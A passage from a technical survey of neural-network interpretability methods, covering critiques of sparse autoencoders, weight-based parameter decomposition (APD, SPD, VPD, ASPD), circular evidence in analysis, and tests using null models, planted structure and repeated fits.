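This approximation to x² is exact at whole numbers and too high by at most 0.25 in between. The next layer uses only one direction in the four-dimensional activation space, (1, 1, 2, 2). But if all inputs are equally common, the leading principal component explains about 76% of the variance and separates positive inputs from negative ones. It is perpendicular to the direction the next layer uses, because x² does not depend on the sign of x. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a version with ten neurons, then imagine a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. An SAE fitted to that layer could produce many latents that seem to relate to some task, although the next layer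 uses none of them.

Commenters on the post replied that researchers can intervene on a feature to check whether it affects the output, and that it is useful to know that a model represents red squares even if it processes colour and shape separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for single neurons, which represent the activations with no error. They think the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computations.

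They accept that their argument is suggestive, not decisive. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. In Mistral, interventions showed that the model did use the weekday circle found in its activations.

Three suggested remedies are to guess the functional form better, use information from several layers, or use the weights. Using several layers may not be enough. If a layer only rotates the curve in the data, a tool fitted to the activations before and after that layer will still find the curve.

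### Substitutes with a different form

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Goodfire's team on its own method, raises a further objection to tools such as the transcoder. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. It describes a computation, but it replaces the layer with simpler functions of a different functional form. A researcher who understands those functions still has to relate them to the layer's own weights and nonlinearities.

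Bushnaq and colleagues say that with a substitute, it is hard to know which weights to edit to change one behaviour, and hard to predict what the network will do on inputs unlike those used to fit the substitute. But a decomposition of the real weights can also fail on new inputs if the researcher has misjudged which parts are needed for those inputs.

### What a weight component does

The simplest component of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs that multiple of u. Any weight matrix is a sum of such components, but it can be split in endlessly many ways, so a method needs further conditions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three, based on the idea that the best description is the shortest:

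- **Faithfulness.** The components sum to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality.** As few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

Components that meet all three are candidates for the network's mechanisms, the separate steps of its algorithm. For example, a mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers. Removing it should change the network's output only on texts that depend on that fact.

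The weekday circle shows how decomposing weights differs from fitting an SAE. Suppose that a layer passes the weekday plane on unchanged. Two perpendicular components are enough to do this, and most days need both. Seven components, one pointing towards each day, could not do it with only one in use at a time, because the components must sum to the layer's weights. If each were strong enough to reproduce its own day alone, all seven together would make every output 3.5 times too long. If they were scaled down to sum to the weights, Tuesday's component would supply only two sevenths of the output for Tuesday.

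Suppose the layer instead has seven neurons, each computing ReLU(2.66 × dot product − 1.66) for its own day. Each neuron's row of weights can be a component. When the input is Tuesday, removing any of the other six, wholly or partly, changes nothing because those neurons already output 0. The same weekday activations enter both layers, so an SAE fitted to them would give the same latents, but the first layer's weights give two components and the second layer's give seven.

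### How the methods define "needed" and "simple"

**Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).** In the method of Braun and colleagues, each component P_c can span all the network's weight matrices. The first loss term is the mean squared difference between the original weights θ and the sum of the components. To decide which components an input needs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, then keeps the k with the largest estimates. A second term compares the outputs of the full and reduced networks:

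D(f(x | θ), f(x | sum of the top k components))

Here D measures the distance between two outputs. The measure of simplicity is close to a count of ranks, the number of independent directions that each matrix uses:

Σ |λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

The λ are the singular values of a component's matrices and measure the strength of each of those directions. The sum covers only the components active on the input.

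**Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD).** Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build simplicity into the form by splitting each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. They also define "needed" by removal. A small trained network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

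m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 0.8 keeps between 80% and 100% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can keep anywhere from 0% to 100%. Training requires the masked network to match the original output, and a penalty Σ|g|ᵖ pushes the importances down.

Random masks test whether the unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination, which is stricter than removing them all at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both would not change the output, but removing only one would, so both count as important.

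**Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).** Random masks may miss the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradient ascent to search for the permitted masks that make the output as wrong as possible. A remainder term holds the part of the original weights that the subcomponents fail to reproduce, and training keeps it small.

They also found that rank one was not simple enough. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to another rank-one matrix, and some subcomponents did seem to have two roles, depending on the sign of the dot product. VPD therefore adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is needed. If F is the sum of |g|ᵖ for one subcomponent over a batch of text, its penalty is proportional to

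F log₂(1 + F)

A subcomponent fully needed at 200 positions adds about 1,530 to the penalty. Two subcomponents, each fully needed at 100 positions, add about 1,332 together, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this penalty is the best measure of simplicity.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that local loss landscape decomposition also finds sparsely used directions among the weights, but reconstructs the gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

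### Small networks with expected answers

The first test was the network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Its weight matrix W has one column for each feature, and an input with one active feature uses only that feature's column. The expected components are therefore the five columns. Standard matrix factorisation could find at most two components, because W has rank two.

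APD and SPD both recovered the columns, here and in a larger network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The table compares each column with its best-matching component:

| Network | Measure (1 is perfect) | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Ratio of lengths | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 1.000 |
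| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Ratio of lengths | 0.935 | 1.010 |

APD's components were too short, probably because the simplicity penalty also shrinks them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted an identity matrix in the middle of each network. In the smaller network, SPD split this matrix into two subcomponents, as expected, although it had 20 available. APD failed on this network.

A harder test used a network that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 components, one for each input. APD also split the weights leading out into about 100 components, while SPD split them into 50 that were nearly always needed together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50.

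Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to its choice of k. But they say they were originally unsure of the correct answer for the outgoing weights, so this part of the test could not independently confirm either method. SPD's result also depended on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too low, several subcomponents were active for the same input. When it was too high, the rank-50 component split into about 100 pieces, as in APD.

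SPD also handled versions of this network with the neurons spread over two or three layers, although these results varied with the random starting point. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained, which has 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

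The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text without the remainder term. Lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones randomly masked | 2.84 | 26.9% |
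| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, but the 205 at each position leave out much of what it learned late in training. The gap looks large in the last column because the loss improves slowly late in training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents gave 10% on the same measure, although the comparison is rough because the models are so different.

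Deliberately harmful masks caused more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst mask, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when the team removed all the weight matrices. The unimportant subcomponents therefore don't meet the definition, which requires that they be removable in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may not be desirable, but it is unclear how much is enough.

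The evidence on feature splitting is better. VPD used between about 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even when the number available increased eightfold, with similar sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. The number of available subcomponents therefore did not determine how many VPD used, although the strength of the penalties still could.

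VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, though VPD's performance depended less on being evaluated on the objective it was trained for. A language model judged VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders, once the team ignored importances below 0.1.

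Decomposing weights was particularly useful for attention, where one computation can be spread over several heads. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query weights was active on forms of "to be". It interacted with two others, one for "it" and one for words such as "there" and "it" that often come before those verbs. The subcomponents in this layer typically spanned several heads, so examining one head at a time would have revealed only parts of them. Editing subcomponents by hand also changed how the model predicts emoticons.

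### The assumptions that remain

Weight decomposition does not assume that the network's features are directions in activation space. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. They also expect mechanisms to explain feature geometry, though the tests so far do not establish this. For example, an SAE latent for Einstein may point partly in a physics direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction.

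The methods do make four other assumptions about form:

- **Components add.** A sum is a natural choice for weights, but a nonlinearity can make the effect of two components together differ from the sum of their separate effects.
- **Removal means setting to zero.** The methods reduce a component's weights towards zero to see whether the network needs it. A different reference point could make different components necessary.
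- **Simple means low rank, or rarely needed.** Rank depends on how the architecture divides the weights into matrices. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the same computation may therefore look more complex when it is spread over several layers.
- **Each input uses few components.** Bushnaq and colleagues take it for granted that networks don't use all their mechanisms on every input, since otherwise there would be no separable parts to find.

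In practice, decomposing weights also involves directions, because each rank-one subcomponent responds to one direction and writes along another. A mechanism that works on a whole plane therefore appears as at least two subcomponents, and SPD and VPD need a further clustering step to join them. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering step for VPD but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable without it, so their results are weaker evidence about multi-dimensional mechanisms than about one-dimensional ones.

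When subcomponents are always needed together, nothing in the method favors one set of axes over another. For example, the 50 subcomponents of the outgoing weights had no individually meaningful directions, and only their sum could be interpreted.

Weight decomposition also depends on data, because researchers use a particular collection of text to identify which components are needed. They therefore cannot separate two mechanisms that the network always uses together on that text. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post made a related point about safety, that knowing a classifier's weights perfectly does not tell a researcher what its two classes are. Researchers still describe weight components by looking at the inputs for which the network needs them, much as they do with SAE latents.

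### Cost, scale and settings

In APD, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so if the number of components grows with the network, total memory could grow with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues replied that most mechanisms are probably low-rank, so versions that use less memory should be possible, and that fitting SAEs to every layer and then working out the connections between them might take even more resources. SPD confirmed that memory use can be reduced. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one subcomponent of it takes only 3,840 numbers.

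APD was also very sensitive to k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. SPD replaces k with the strength of a penalty on importance, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say the method is much less sensitive to this setting. SPD also avoids estimating importance from gradients, because those estimates can be badly wrong when removing a component has a different effect from changing it slightly. However, VPD has five loss terms to balance, and its paper includes a detailed procedure for tuning them.

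Scale is the largest remaining obstacle. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that these methods have been demonstrated on models of up to about 100 million parameters, much smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which SAEs are already public.

Bushnaq is an author of both the critique of activation methods and APD, SPD and VPD, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw five examples and had to pick the one that did not belong with a component. For Gemma, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's components, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with components from their method. VPD also did clearly worse on Qwen. They argue that VPD learns mainly from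 the network's final output, which is a poor guide to a matrix deep inside a large model. Adding a loss at the matrix's own output improved VPD, but their method still did better. However, they were testing a rival to their own method, and better settings might improve VPD's results.

Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), gives each weight component its own latent, as in an SAE. When the latent is active, the component is switched on. Training requires the latents to reconstruct the activations and the active components to reconstruct the matrix's output:

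‖Wx − Σ u_c(v_c · x)‖², summed over the active components

ASPD worked even on the matrix from Qwen-3-8B, but it scales by dropping two conditions that set VPD apart from activation methods: that the components sum to W, and that they can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped them because adding the corresponding losses had mixed or negative effects. ASPD also brings back the SAE's assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so the two approaches are less distinct than Goodfire suggests.

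*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) extended weight decomposition to a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, by changing the measure of simplicity from rank to the number of connections. Its units have few connections to their inputs and outputs, and one version needs only the weights and no data. Unlike rank, the number of connections depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so the method gives those axes a special role, even though researchers first looked for other directions because neurons were polysemantic.

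## When a decomposition only returns its own assumptions

The parts a decomposition method returns always have the form the researcher chose, whether it decomposes activations or weights. An SAE returns directions and a block-sparse featurizer returns blocks, whatever the network contains. This leads to the objection that a decomposition can only return what the researcher assumed.

Evidence for a claim is circular if the method would have produced it whether or not the claim was true. Whether a method gives circular evidence therefore depends on the claim being tested. For example, an SAE can give circular evidence that features are sparse and still give good evidence that a model plans its rhymes in advance.

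### Sparsity as an assumption and as a finding

A TopK SAE with k = 32 activates at most 32 latents on every input. If a researcher then reports that the model represents each token with about 32 features, that number comes from the researcher's choice of k. An SAE with a sparsity penalty has no fixed limit, but a larger penalty coefficient λ still gives fewer active latents. The same problem affects other forms, such as SpaDE, whose latents always sum to 1. Researchers therefore can't use it to discover that concepts compete for a fixed total.

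Training does not force a sparse reconstruction to be accurate, so accuracy at a given level of sparsity is real evidence. So far that evidence is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions. The model's performance fell by 10% with SAEs trained on text for one task and by 40% with SAEs trained on general text.

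Reconstruction accuracy also becomes weaker evidence as the dictionary grows. With one latent for every data point, any dataset would have a perfect sparse reconstruction. Sparsity doesn't show that the latents are interpretable either. Sharkey and colleagues consider it a poor proxy for interpretability, because training can increase sparsity through feature splitting and absorption.

### Names checked on the examples that suggested them

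Researchers often name a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages. The 100 that activate it most strongly are about Paris, and the other 900 are about other cities. A researcher reads 20 of the top 100, names the latent "Paris", and checks the name on another 20 of the top 100. The name fits all 20, although it fits only a tenth of the 1,000 passages. This check would also miss any passages about Paris that don't activate the latent.

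Such names can be convincing even when they are wrong. According to Sharkey and colleagues, strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction. They also describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from (Bolukbasi et al., 2021). More examples from the same collection would probably have confirmed whichever meaning people had chosen.

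To break this circle, the researcher needs a test that the name could fail. They can use the name to predict the latent's activity on another collection of text, on inputs that activate it weakly, and on new passages written to match it. They can also predict the effect of intervening on the latent, then intervene and compare. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further with an image model, replacing its curve-detecting parts with simple ones they built by hand from their explanation. Sharkey and colleagues regret that interpretability researchers have commonly treated descriptions as conclusions without testing them in these ways.

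### A good fit as evidence for the theory behind the form

Researchers designed SAEs around the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues cite SAEs' success in finding seemingly interpretable latents as evidence for the weak linear hypothesis. That evidence is circular if SAEs would have found equally interpretable latents in a network organised in some other way.

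Mendel describes a thought experiment in which this happens. It involves a space that contains a point for every sentence on the internet, where the distance between two points is the difference in meaning between the sentences. The points would form clusters, because many sentences are about similar things. A sentence about a blue boat would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats.

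If training an SAE is similar to clustering, an SAE fitted to this space would probably have one latent for blue things and another for boats. Both would be easy to interpret, and both would be active for the blue boat. A researcher could reasonably report two features that combine by addition, even though the space is organised by distance rather than by a list of features. The clusters exist because people write a lot about some subjects and little about others, so any space that reflected meaning would contain them.

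Mendel acknowledges that the activations of language models are not really spaces of this kind, so the example shows only that the inference can fail. He also expects the alternative to become less plausible if SAEs eventually reconstruct activations well from a few accurately described latents. Good results from an SAE can therefore support the theory behind it, but only to the extent that rival theories predict worse results.

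### How much a result should change a belief

Probabilities make this easier to see. Let p be the probability that the assumed structure is real, before the test. Let a be the chance of a successful result if the structure is real, and b the chance of the same result if it isn't. After a success, the probability that the structure is real is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table applies this to two invented tests, starting from p = 0.5:

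| | Success if the structure is real | Success if it is not | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that nearly always succeeds | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Test that can easily fail | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The test that can easily fail misses a real structure one time in five, but one success on it provides as much evidence as 39 independent successes on the other test. Refitting an SAE to the same activations from a new random starting point does not give an independent result.

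Researchers rarely know b, how often their method would succeed on a network without the structure, unless they run it on one. Without an estimate of b, a high success rate is little evidence that the network has the structure.

An assumption is harmless when the result could have been different. The Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves, but it doesn't guarantee that a few waves will account for nearly all of the list. The transform produced only a few frequencies for modular addition but all of them for modular multiplication, so the simple result for addition was informative.

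### Why no form is free of assumptions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied disentanglement, a problem closely related to feature decomposition, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means trying to learn a separate latent for each factor behind the data, such as the size and position of an object in a picture, without labels for those factors. They showed that a researcher working on this problem cannot avoid circularity by assuming nothing and letting the data determine the parts.

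Suppose that size a and position b are independent and that both follow the standard bell curve. Now define two new quantities:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as a and b. A program that draws pictures from a and b could use u and v instead, by first converting them back to a and b. It would draw the same pictures equally often, so someone who has only the pictures can't tell which pair is the real one. Yet a latent for u would mix size and position, because changing u alone changes both.

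Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new quantity depends on every factor and the data stay the same. They proved this only for independent factors but expect a similar result for dependent ones. They conclude that a researcher needs assumptions about the method, so that it selects particular solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions are the right ones.

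An SAE's assumptions rule out many of these mixtures. If two features are rarely active together and combine by addition, most activations lie along one of two lines. Axes that mix the features would not follow those lines, so they would require two latents where one was enough. Independent component analysis can separate independent signals that combine linearly for a similar reason, provided that the signals do not follow a bell curve. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also depends on restrictions of this kind. These restrictions make the answer unique, but not necessarily correct. If the network combines features in some other way, the method may still return one set of directions, which need not correspond to anything the network uses.

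Locatello and colleagues also trained over 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. All six methods use a penalty to encourage the latents to be statistically independent. Stronger penalties generally made the latents sampled during training less correlated. But researchers normally use the average value of each latent as the representation, and with one exception, stronger penalties generally made those averages more correlated.

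The penalties did not reliably separate the true factors either. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Adding the strength of the penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the models that disentangled well. These methods differ from SAEs, but in both cases a low penalty shows that training achieved what the researcher asked for, which is not enough to show that the latents match the real factors.

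### Why fewer restrictions make matters worse

Interventions test what the network does instead of how well a form fits, but they also require an assumption about form. To copy a variable from one run of a network to another, a researcher must first specify how the activations store it. An alignment map does this by rewriting the activation in new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from the other run, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network continue. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. DAS uses a linear map, which assumes that the variable lies in a flat subspace.

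Some variables may not be stored that way, so it is tempting to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network perfectly, under five conditions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
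- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions suggest why this works. Since no two inputs share an activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, there is some activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into that activation. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, so the perfect score is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

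Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable in practice. They prove that untrained transformers almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if the calculations involve no rounding. The condition on outputs can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all outputs.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names. With flexible maps, it matched untrained Pythia language models with a score of 100% at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the score for an untrained network was over 80%. In terms of the probability example, removing the restriction on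 the map raised b almost to 1.

The restricted maps were more informative because they could fail. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A flexible map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

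The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. On the task with vectors, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose some maps that have only memorised the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues describe the remaining problem as a dilemma. A linear map may miss how a network stores a variable, but an unrestricted map can find the variable almost anywhere, and there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. The same trade-off applies to decompositions. A more flexible form may describe the network better, but it is also more likely to fit structure that isn't there.

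### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar argument over brain scans. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) criticised double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. The paper showed that widely used methods found spurious effects in pure noise.

The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, presents a simulation of how this happens. In it, a brain region responds equally to conditions A and B. The researcher locates the region by looking for places that respond more to A than to D. Noise that raises the response to A makes a place more likely to be selected, so the selected region seems to prefer A to B. This false difference was significant at p < 0.01, but it disappeared when the researcher located the region with separate data.

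*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which neurons show no overall change in activity after a treatment. When the researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the group that started low seems to have become more active. Some of those neurons were low only by chance, so we would expect their activity to be higher at the next measurement even without the treatment.

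Searching a large dictionary carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher searches a million latents for one that separates ten texts about deception from ten others. If every latent switched on or off at random, like a coin flip, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels, and the chance that at least one did would be 61%. That latent would be right on about ten of 20 new texts. Real latents are inactive on most texts, so the odds would differ, but a search through many candidates still favours those that match by chance.

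Separate data solves this problem, but it doesn't help when the form itself guarantees the result. For example, a TopK SAE with k = 32 activates at most 32 latents on any text, including new ones. A definition quoted in The Psychologist covers both cases: "A circular analysis is one whose assumptions distort its results." This definition agrees with the conclusion from the probability example that assumptions alone don't make an analysis circular.

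### The reply that all measurement depends on theory

One response to the circularity charge is that it applies to every science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that all observations depend on theory, and use SAEs as their main example. Using a TopK or JumpReLU SAE means assuming that features are sparse and linear, and also that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important, since these SAEs remove weak activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that people most easily hold the wrong assumptions when they believe they hold none.

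This is a good answer to anyone who demands a method without assumptions, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues supports it, but it doesn't excuse circular evidence. A mercury thermometer relies on the assumption that mercury expands as it warms, but that assumption doesn't determine whether the thermometer reads 10 or 30 degrees. If it read 20 degrees in every room, nobody would defend it by saying that all measurement depends on theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be falsifiable, which means that some possible result would count against them.

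### How theory-first work can be circular

A researcher who starts from a theory states the main assumption openly, but can still collect evidence that was bound to support it. The experiments with alignment maps are an extreme case, because training adjusts the map until the network behaves like the proposed algorithm. The regression onto a weekday circle can have the same weakness, because with enough dimensions it also fits a circle with the days in random order.

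A theory can also seem to gain support from facts that were already known. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that analyses which present existing knowledge as new discovery have affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. He recommends building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether a proposed discovery goes beyond it. For the circle of months, the benchmark could be how often months occur together in text. These frequencies alone predict a circle, so a new theory of how networks represent time gains little support from also predicting one.

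Trying several forms has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of ten forms describes the network correctly. The correct form would pass a test 80% of the time, and each wrong form would pass 10% of the time, independently of the others. If none of the ten is correct, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. If one is correct, the chance is 92%. So when at least one form passes, the probability that the list contains the correct form rises only from 50% to 59%. If a researcher had tested a single form with a 50% chance of being correct, a pass would have raised that probability to 89%. A reader can allow for this difference only if the researcher also reports the forms that failed.

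## Testing one functional form against another

A researcher can avoid circular evidence by running tests that the chosen form could fail, and by running the same tests on a rival form. The six main kinds of test are given here in a sensible order for running them. Null models come first because every later result is hard to interpret without them.

### Null models

The simplest null model for claims about what a network has learned is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. One version kept the mean and variance of every weight matrix, another also kept the trained token embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training. The team fitted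 TopK SAEs to the trained and random networks. To score each latent, a language model described it from the text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The random networks scored noticeably lower only in the smaller models. Reconstruction accuracy was often similar too. Scores fell to about chance only when the team fed the trained model random noise instead of token embeddings, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

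A latent with a good description is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature. The random networks still received real text, in which most words and topics are rare, and a random layer can pass this sparse structure on. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random layers may also sharpen it, but they leave open which of these explains the Pythia results. They also accept that an SAE might be describing the random network correctly, since preserving the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation.

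One measurement did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. The team calculated how evenly each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had a fixed random dictionary. In the second, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the dictionary and the thresholds. The table gives the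 variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs, and the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on changing one fact about a city without changing others. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input.

| | Fully trained | Dictionary near random start | Random dictionary | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

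The near-random version also almost matched the full SAE on automatic interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. But it is not a true null model, because it can still learn a great deal in training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular. The two strictly random versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The results show that the standard tests are too easy, not that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of evaluation methods.

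To compare two forms, a researcher should fit both to the trained network and to a random one. Suppose a block-sparse featurizer beats an SAE by 0.10 in R² on the trained network and by 0.09 on the random one. Nearly all of its advantage then comes from the text or the flexibility of blocks. The researcher can then look for a measurement that distinguishes the two networks, as the spread over tokens did, or limit the claim to the structure of the input.

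### Planted structure

A method can do better on a trained network than on a random one and still return the wrong parts. To check whether the parts are right, a researcher needs data whose true parts are known.

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and sparsity, then counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They tested TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

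| | TopK | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally common | 99.9% recovered | Almost none (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) |
| Some directions much rarer than others | 43% recovered | 7–9% recovered |

The three failing SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance in the first case, and all four explained about 71% in the second, so nobody could have detected the failure from the reconstructions. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they limit the number of active latents, so a small change to the functional form can determine whether an SAE finds nearly all the features or almost none.

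The test is harder than a real model in that 20 directions are active in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20%, compared with about 7% for the Gemma SAEs with 160 active latents. It is easier in that the directions were independent of each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide larger synthetic datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. They treat the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. On their data, matching-pursuit SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features. Matching pursuit had done well on its designers' own synthetic trees, as SpaDE had on clusters built to suit it, so a form should also be tested on planted data that its designers did not choose.

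To test two rival forms, a researcher should plant a dataset for each hypothesis and fit both forms to each dataset. For the days of the week, one dataset would contain seven fixed points on a circle and the other would contain points all the way around it. A two-dimensional block reconstructs both datasets perfectly, so the researcher would need a statistic other than reconstruction error to distinguish them, such as the number of activations that fall between days.

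When a method fails to recover the planted parts, the researcher can compare its loss at the correct answer with its loss after training. If the loss at the correct answer is lower, the form may be fine and the training needs to change, for example with more data or different starting weights. Jerpelea and Ananthram found this problem with blocks of mixed sizes. If the loss at the correct answer is higher, more training will not help, because the wrong parts give a lower loss than the planted ones, and the researcher has to change the penalty or the form.

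### Repetition

The correct decomposition of a real network is unknown, but a researcher can at least fit the same form twice and check whether it yields the same parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent with one latent in the other SAE to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both gave that pairing, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

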